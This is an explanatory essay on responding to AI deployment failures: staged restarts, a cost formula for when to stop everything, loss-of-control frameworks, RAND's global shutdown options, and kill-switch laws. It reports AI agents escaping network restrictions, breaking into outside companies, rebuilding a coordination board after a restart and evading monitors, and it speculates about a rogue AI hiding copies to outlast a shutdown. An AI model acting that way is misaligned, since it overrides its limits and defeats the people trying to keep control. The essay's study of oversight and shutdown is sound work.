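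Starting copies gradually can keep them from overloading a system they share. Suppose 1,000 copies each need one read from a database that can serve 20 reads a second, and each retries after waiting ten seconds. If all of them start together, only 200 succeed before the others time out and retry, which can start a metastable failure. If 20 start each second, all 1,000 are running after 50 seconds. AWS limited incoming work for much the same reason during its outage that October.

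Engineers rarely see this problem before an incident. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) says such behaviour is probably hard to test, because the system doesn't normally run in the condition that would trigger it. Companies could create that condition deliberately by restarting an entire test region at once.

Restoring slowly also shifts harm, because users whose service could already be running have to wait. Google Cloud (2026) accepted this delay after a power failure at a London data centre on October 20, 2026. The building lost power at about 7 AM local time, and power returned to the computer halls at 8:20. But the storage devices had stopped abruptly and were still recovering. The engineers chose not to restart services that would have made the storage problems worse, and began readmitting traffic only at 11:45, after checking the storage.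 By 1:08 PM, 99.5% of the virtual machines were healthy.

Customers therefore waited nearly three and a half hours for traffic to resume after power returned. Google delayed traffic to prevent data loss, which is a good reason because lost data may be unrecoverable, while a delay is temporary. The company is nonetheless looking for ways to recover faster from a sudden loss of power.

Before restarting an AI deployment, operators should also check that they have removed whatever let the problem happen, not just what it left behind. OpenAI's agents set up their second message board in July 2026, after the company had rebuilt the shared repository and restarted its evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

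One successful test isn't enough. Microsoft's security team points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, so it recommends sustained testing under varied conditions and a watch period after each stage of a fix. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how long to watch. If a share p of answers is faulty and the operators check n independent answers, the chance that they see no fault at all is:

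```
(1 - p)^n

for p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 3,000:   0.999^3000 = 0.05
```

After 3,000 clean answers, the operators can be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than one answer in 1,000. They need about 300,000 clean answers to be equally confident that it affects fewer than one in 100,000. These figures hold only if the checks would detect a fault and the sample resembles normal use. If the assistant errs only when a bakery changes its recipe at 4 AM, the operators can learn little from an afternoon of clean answers.

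The company in the worked case might restore its assistant like this:

| Stage | Requests a second | What the assistant may do | Time for 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Answer questions that don't concern equipment | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | Answer any question | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | Propose settings for a person to approve | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 300 | Everything | 10 seconds |

The times in the last column are minimums. From stage 3 onwards, the pace is limited by how fast people can check the settings, so the company might approve only a small share of them through the assistant and leave the others with the backup. The company also has to keep the backup's 120 places free until the end of stage 4, or it will have nowhere to send users if the fault comes back.

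It is safer to discard the held actions, tell the customers, and let the assistant work out new ones from current information. A temperature setting from five hours ago may be wrong now even if it came from a healthy task, and someone has probably already freed the passenger in the stuck lift. Releasing the whole queue at once would also repeat Google's problem on the customers' equipment.

### What official guidance recommends

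Published advice agrees on stopping the harm first but is less helpful on what follows:

| | Before containment | Containment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Confirm the type of incident and its severity | Reversible steps, chosen by type | Find out what the incident affected, repair, re-enable features gradually |
| Microsoft | No investigation needed | Block known bad inputs, filter, restrict access within the first hour | Widen the measures over 24 hours, then fix the source over days or weeks |
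| OpenAI, for its own research | Up to 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false | Pause the activity | Clearer rules on who can approve a restart |

The Isle of Man centre asks responders to classify an incident before they contain it, whereas Microsoft wants them to have at least one step ready that doesn't depend on the cause. Operators can follow both recommendations if that step is a hold on irreversible actions, because they can apply it immediately and then classify the incident before choosing anything harder to undo. Microsoft's security team also has some people investigate while others contain the incident.

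Microsoft recommends explicit entry and exit criteria for each stage, which may be the most useful advice for getting the order right. In the worked case, the criterion for revoking the old credential might be "every healthy command in the last ten minutes used the new one". Someone under pressure can check that more reliably than they can remember why the rule exists.

Neither guide explains how to handle a component that a failing system shares with healthy users. The Isle of Man centre advises revoking or replacing a misbehaving agent's credentials, but doesn't say to check who else uses them or to give those users new ones first. A small organisation that followed this advice literally could cut off its own backup if the backup used the same credentials.

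OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline for a decision and favours stopping when responders are unsure. That suits research runs, where a mistaken pause mainly delays the company's work. In a service with millions of users, a mistaken pause would shift more harm onto users, so it would be better to automatically hold dangerous actions than to pause the whole service. Thirty minutes is also long for a fault that spreads in seconds.

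A sequence also needs someone with the authority to start it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined leading AI developers' safety frameworks and other public documents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They found that the documents named someone who could expand a system's deployment inside the company, but nobody who could pause, restrict or reroute it. Companies may well have given people this authority without publishing it. Still, Carlucci and colleagues are right that a correct step can become useless if it comes too late.

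In a later OpenAI incident, detection was fast enough, and nearly all the delay came between the start of human review and the stop. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

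### When the order must change

The worked sequence assumes that the holds work and that the company has a few minutes to prepare the backup. If a fault spreads quickly, the company may not have that time. If tainted tasks double every minute, one task becomes about 1,000 during a ten-minute preparation. In that case, the company should cut the faulty assistant off broadly and restore the healthy parts afterwards, as Airlock does with its fence-then-prune method.

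The company can decide by comparing two costs:

```
cost of preparing first = loss per minute despite the holds × minutes to prepare
cost of cutting off now = loss to users who have no service until the backup is ready
```

If preparing the backup takes ten minutes and $500 of damage a minute gets past the holds, preparing first costs $5,000. If cutting off the deployment immediately would cost users $2,000, the company should cut it off first. If only $50 a minute gets past the holds, waiting costs $500, so the company should prepare the backup first. This comparison doesn't work for losses that money can't repair or when the rate of damage is growing.

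The order also changes when there is an active adversary. Someone who has stolen the shared credential may use it to create more credentials, alter logs or interfere with the backup, and an orderly handover gives them more time to do so. Partial steps that they can see may also warn them. In that case the company should revoke the credential before the backup has a new one, and accept that florists and greenhouses will lose control of their equipment for a while. It should save evidence where the intruder can't reach it, and deliver the new credential through a channel the intruder can't read.

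If the company gives the backup its own credential before the incident, it can revoke the stolen one immediately without harming the florists. In the bad order above, that would have saved the 48,000 settings. Separate credentials cost very little compared with spare servers, so companies should probably fix this dependency first.

In the third case, the backup has the same fault as the system it backs up. In the London power failure, the data centre had two controllers for its emergency generators, one active and one on standby. Google Cloud found that both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors. Engineers had disconnected one of the two mains supplies for repairs, but the sensors still registered voltage on it. When the other supply failed, neither controller started the generators.

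Shared software can cause an AI backup to fail in the same way. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supported all of Google's Gemini models, and customers in US regions and on the global endpoint had higher error rates for nearly two hours. Moving users from one Gemini model to another would have done little to help. Bypassing the filter might have restored answers, but it would have removed a protection that users still needed. Google's engineers reversed the change and added capacity to the filter.

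If the company in the worked case discovers that its backup reads the same corrupted memory, it has to skip the move and go straight from the holds to a reduced service. It can refuse most questions, send people as many of the ten urgent requests a second as its staff can handle, and ask customers to control their equipment by hand. It also has to extend the hold to the backup, so florists and greenhouses lose automatic settings too. The backup would have given them wrong temperatures as well, so this isn't necessarily shifted harm. To avoid discovering the problem halfway through the sequence, the company can start testing the backup within the first minute and finish before it moves anyone.

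## When should operators stop everything at once?

Operators should stop everything at once if they expect the fault to do more harm while they trace it than a full stop would. A full stop also halts the healthy parts of the deployment. The alternative is to keep the deployment running while engineers trace the fault, then block only the affected tasks. Tracing saved most of the healthy work in the Airlock tests, but Airlock had a complete log and usually confirmed containment in under a second. An operator without such a log may need minutes or hours.

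### The calculation

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being true, a real fault causes h units of harm a minute, tracing takes T minutes, and stopping everything for that long costs C units. The units can be dollars or any other measure that suits both sides. Operators should stop first if:

```
p × h × T > C
```

If h is 50 and T is 4, waiting causes 200 units of harm when the alert is true and none when it is false. With C at 80, the threshold is 80/200, so operators should stop if they think the alert is more than 40% likely to be true. At 60%, the expected harm from waiting is 120 units, so stopping does less harm. At 20%, it is only 40 units, so they should trace first.

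Tracing time can matter less than the formula suggests. If a stop costs 20 units a minute and nothing else, T appears on both sides and cancels out. The threshold is then 20/50, or 40%, whether tracing takes four minutes or four hours. T matters when part of the cost is fixed, such as the cost of redoing interrupted jobs. Suppose the 80 units consist of 40 for restarting and 10 for each minute of lost service:

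| Tracing time | Harm if the alert is true | Cost of the stop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

If tracing takes a minute, a full stop can't be the better choice, even when the alert is certainly true. When tracing takes longer, the probability of a true alert needed to justify a full stop falls towards 20%, unless the stop lasts long enough to cause new losses, such as the bakery's spoiled dough.

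A full stop also has to be better than less disruptive steps. Suppose a hold on irreversible actions causes 15 units of harm and prevents 90% of the harm from the failure. A full stop would cause 65 more units of harm than the hold and prevent at most the remaining 20, so it isn't worth it even if the alert is certainly correct. This is why the sequence in the previous section starts with a hold.

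The probability p can be low even when the monitoring is good. Suppose one in 1,000 agent runs goes wrong, and a monitor flags half of the bad runs and 1% of the healthy ones. In 100,000 runs it flags 50 bad ones and 999 healthy ones, so an alert is correct about 5% of the time. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the run, the probability rises to about 71%. One quick check can therefore move p from well below the 40% threshold to well above it. But two monitors built on the same model will often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

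The absence of an alert is weak evidence too. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the monitoring might do better on ordinary faults.

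### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. If the rate doubles every minute, a fault that does 50 units of harm in the first minute does 100 in the second, 200 in the third and 400 in the fourth, for a total of 750. The threshold then falls from 40% to about 11%.

Irreversible harm can lower the threshold much further. Suppose a real fault also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster during tracing, and the disaster would do a million units of harm. That adds 1,000 units to the expected harm and lowers the threshold to about 7%. If the disaster would do ten million units of harm, the threshold is below 1%, and operators should stop at almost every alert. The decision then depends on a figure nobody can check. Stops can also do irreversible harm, for example to someone who falls ill in a stuck lift while the dispatching system is off,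 and operators have to include that harm in C.

Some stops fail. If a stop works with probability s, the condition becomes:

```
p × s × h × T > C
```

With s at 0.5, the threshold doubles to 80%. If s is below 0.4, the stop isn't justified even when the alert is certain. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single plug shuts them off. Operators can only learn how well their stop works by testing it, and a test on one server is weak evidence of how well it would work across thousands.

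The last assumption is that operators count everyone's losses. Suppose customers and members of the public bear 60 of the 80 units that the stop costs. An operator that counts only its own 20 will stop at 10%, when it should wait for 40%. But outsiders bear much of the harm from the fault too. If the operator bears only a twentieth of it, or 10 of the 200 units, it will never stop, because even a certain fault costs it less than the stop does. In general:

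```
operator's threshold = right threshold × (its share of the stop's cost / its share of the fault's harm)
                     = 0.4 × (0.25 / 0.05)
                     = 2
```

An operator whose threshold is above 1 never stops. A selfish operator may stop too often if it can push more of the harm from stopping onto other people, or too rarely if it can push more of the harm from the fault onto them.

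### The case for stopping early

Faults can spread faster than people can investigate them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. These were internal tests, so C was small and even a doubtful alert would have justified a full stop. The incident is weaker evidence for stopping a service that millions of people use.

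Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for agents that can make many changes in that time. That delay is part of T, although operators tend to measure T from when they see the alert.

Stopping everything also requires less knowledge than containing a fault selectively. For selective containment, operators have to know every route the fault could take, and they may miss a forgotten credential or an unlogged channel. But an operator that doesn't know its agents share a memory store may also not know that an ambulance service relies on its chatbot. Unknown routes are therefore a reason to stop everything only if the fault is likely to do more harm through them than the stop would do to unknown users. Operators can find out more about both the routes and the users by announcing short stops at quiet times and seeing what breaks.

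The case for stopping early is strongest when a system works against its operators, because it can use the time they spend tracing the problem to copy itself, hide, or alter the logs. But a quick stop depends on someone noticing the problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. Nobody had raised an alarm early enough for a stopping rule to help.

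### The case against

False alarms are the main argument against stopping early. With the monitor described above, operators who stopped at every alert would be wrong 19 times out of 20. For each real fault they stopped, they would also make about 20 unnecessary stops, which would cause 1,600 units of harm. The necessary stop would cause another 80 units and prevent 200.

The harm caused by each stop, C, grows as people come to depend on the system and give up their manual alternatives, and the operator may not notice. An operator that measured C two years ago, when most customers still had staff who could do the work by hand, may now have a threshold that is far too low.

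False alarms may also make operators reluctant to stop next time. Suppose each unnecessary stop reduces the chance that they will respond to the next real fault by ten percentage points. If stopping that fault would save 120 units (the 200 of harm minus the 80 for the stop), each false alarm adds an expected loss of 12 units, which raises the threshold from 40% to 43%. But if the next real fault is a disaster and stopping it would save 10,000 units, each false alarm adds an expected loss of 1,000, and the threshold rises to 90%.

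Nobody seems to have measured this reluctance among AI operators. The ten points are a guess, and the effect could be the opposite, since staff who have stopped and restarted a service several times know how to do it. Operators can get that practice from drills without frightening anyone.

Finer controls weaken the case for a full stop. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account in an emergency. After a halt, it blocks the credentials the agent needs. With this tool, an operator can stop one suspicious agent at 5% confidence and still require 40% before stopping everything.

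### When nobody is in control

The stakes are highest when AI systems no longer respond to anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, responders can do nothing, so society has to prevent those cases. The others need a response plan suited to whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

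In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape, but many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that people can't intervene, much as trading programs can set off a flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically, separate the systems and allow a quick restart. The term is used here in a wider sense than the software that stops requests to a failing server. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown.

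In an adversarial case, an AI system actively resists control, so a quick restart would let it carry on. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalating measures that people authorise one at a time. Each stays in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Three classes of severity apply to both kinds of case:

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
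| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints that need human approval | More monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against the rogue system |
| 1: substantial limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with other countries' help |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

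The threshold for each class of containment should be roughly the damage that the containment would itself do. This is the rule p × h × T > C with p equal to 1. When responders are less certain, the threatened harm has to be greater, so at 20% confidence it has to be five times the damage from containment. Gruetzemacher deals with uncertainty separately, by requiring very high confidence and the highest political approval for Class 2, since such a shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

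The framework is least settled on automatic shutdowns at Class 2. Its summary lists simultaneous shutdowns in several countries as a circuit breaker, but Gruetzemacher also writes that circuit breakers generally don't suit Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. An automatic breaker with an extreme threshold might still be useful if the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, but this is risky because a communications failure could look the same as an attack on the people in charge.

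The rule that a compromised circuit breaker should default to disconnection is another weak point. It is sensible for a group of trading agents but could be dangerous for a system that controls ventilators or traffic signals, where the safe state may be to keep running under simple fixed rules.

Responders also have to recognise which kind of case they are facing, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how. The recommended response to an accident is a pause with a quick restart, but this failed with OpenAI's agents, which rebuilt their message board after the company restarted its tests. Yet the agents might have coordinated because of how OpenAI had set up the tests, without intending to resist control. When responders can't tell, they should plan the restart as if they faced an adversary, because a delayed restart is usually easier to repair than a second escape.

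Gruetzemacher's advice on restarting applies to both kinds of case. Systems should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders have dealt with the cause. An adversarial system might have hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, with a small program that reassembles them once it detects news that restrictions are easing. This is speculative, but if it happened after restrictions were lifted early, the shutdown would have disrupted everyone without containing the system.

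### Global shutdowns

Stopping a rogue AI that had spread around the world would do enormous collateral damage and might not work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND (Vermeer, 2025), considers three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. A single explosion would produce a field strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the public lost its electricity. Other nuclear powers might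 also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Beyond the simple comparison of harms, Vermeer requires that the pulse weaken the AI's ability to threaten people more than it weakens people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, destroying everyone's computers and telephones could help the AI.

#### Internet shutdown

The internet has no central switch. The US government could try to shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would keep working for about a day because many computers keep copies of the records.

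Shutting down the internet's domain name system might not disconnect an AI, which could store numerical IP addresses and do without domain names, since these exist for people's convenience. This would be an extreme case of shifted harm, because banks and hospitals would lose their connections while the AI might keep its own.

Cutting physical connections would be harder for the AI to get around. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but the AI might still use private cables and satellites. Vermeer thinks disconnecting the whole internet fast enough would be physically impossible. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, replies in the later framework that even a partial shutdown would disrupt a rogue AI, although copies of it would probably keep spreading.

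#### AI against AI

The third measure is to release other AI programs. Some would use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete it. This would damage infrastructure less than the other two measures. But a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. By the formula with s in it, a global shutdown with a 10% chance of stopping the AI is justified only if the threatened harm is more than ten times the damage from the shutdown, even if nobody doubts the threat. Only a threat to civilisation could involve that much harm.

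Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and expects them to be the better option when responders can identify the target. The paper therefore gives operators a reason to act while a system still runs in a few known places, and it doesn't argue against stopping an ordinary AI service.

### Does preparation make a shutdown easier to order?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will order a necessary shutdown more readily if they know that society can cope with it. Preparations would start with food supplies, medicines and backup power. They would help mainly in adversarial cases, since circuit breakers trip without an order.

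The arithmetic supports the argument. If preparation halves the harm from a stop from 80 to 40, the threshold for stopping falls from 40% to 20%, and a leader who weighs the harms will act on weaker evidence. But Gruetzemacher offers no data on whether leaders behave this way. They may hesitate for reasons that backup generators don't affect, such as fear of blame for a false alarm.

Waymo's record is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. The company suspended its robotaxis sooner in the 2026 flood, which it had prepared for, than in the 2025 blackout, but the weather forecast may have mattered more than the preparation.

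Preparation can also mislead leaders. If they believe a stop will cause 40 units of harm when it will really cause 80, they will order it at 30% confidence, causing 80 units of harm to prevent an expected 60. An average can also hide people the preparations missed. If most hospitals have backup power but people on home ventilators don't, the expected harm from a shutdown falls and it becomes easier to order, but the danger to those people stays the same.

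Researchers could use crisis exercises to test whether officials order shutdowns sooner when they know emergency supplies are ready. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a similar exercise, researchers could tell half of the groups that supplies were ready and compare when each group ordered a shutdown. They should include false alarms, because a group that shuts everything down too readily would otherwise look well prepared.

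Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter a rogue AI, because a credible threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder to plan. That may be true if the AI wants to survive and knows about the preparations. This deterrent effect is too speculative to justify much spending by itself, but food reserves and backup power would also be useful in other disasters.

### Who must count harm to third parties?

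Lawmakers have mostly required companies to be able to stop their AI systems, and have paid less attention to the people a stop would hurt. An early exception was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The words "as appropriate" would have let developers decide how much weight to give that risk, and the provision would not have covered disruption to ordinary businesses such as bakeries.

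Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a company that supplies a high-risk AI system and has reason to think it breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A company that uses such a system and has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it. The people overseeing the system must be able to halt it in a safe state. The European Commission can ask the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

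None of these duties expressly requires a company to weigh the harm that suspension would do to others. Suppliers can consider that harm when choosing a remedy, and the safe-state requirement also allows for it, since a halt that endangers people is not safe. Public authorities must also act proportionately under general EU law. But a hospital that suspends a risky triage tool may satisfy the Act without considering the effects on nearby hospitals.

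The U.S. proposal that deals most directly with shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to cut off particular users or shut a system down. The Secretary could order such steps after certain incidents, such as when an AI system's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, or when a system interferes with its own shutdown.

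When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure", and whether to require graduated steps such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup. The bill doesn't repeat these requirements for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. Lieu describes the approach as restricting first and shutting down only when nothing less would be enough, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to try a restriction first.

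Under such an order, the company would have to notify users where practicable and tell them how the order might affect them. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for an unnecessary stop. Companies therefore have a reason to stop more than they need to, and the government has little reason to correct them.

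Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the power fast enough in a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is convincing for faults that spread in minutes, because the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order. It doesn't apply to the means of stopping that companies would have to build and maintain themselves, because they could use these without waiting for a government order.

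By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer or revised proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Blocking a model at that stage would avoid some of the harm of shutting it down later, because nobody would depend on it yet.

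The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then be liable for more of the harm a fault causes, and so be more willing to stop the system. The Act would not make them compensate people hurt by an unnecessary stop, who would have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary negligence law. Someone stuck in a lift has no contract with the AI company. The law could protect such people better by requiring operators to find out in advance which emergency and medical services depend on their systems, and to estimate how a stop would affect those services.
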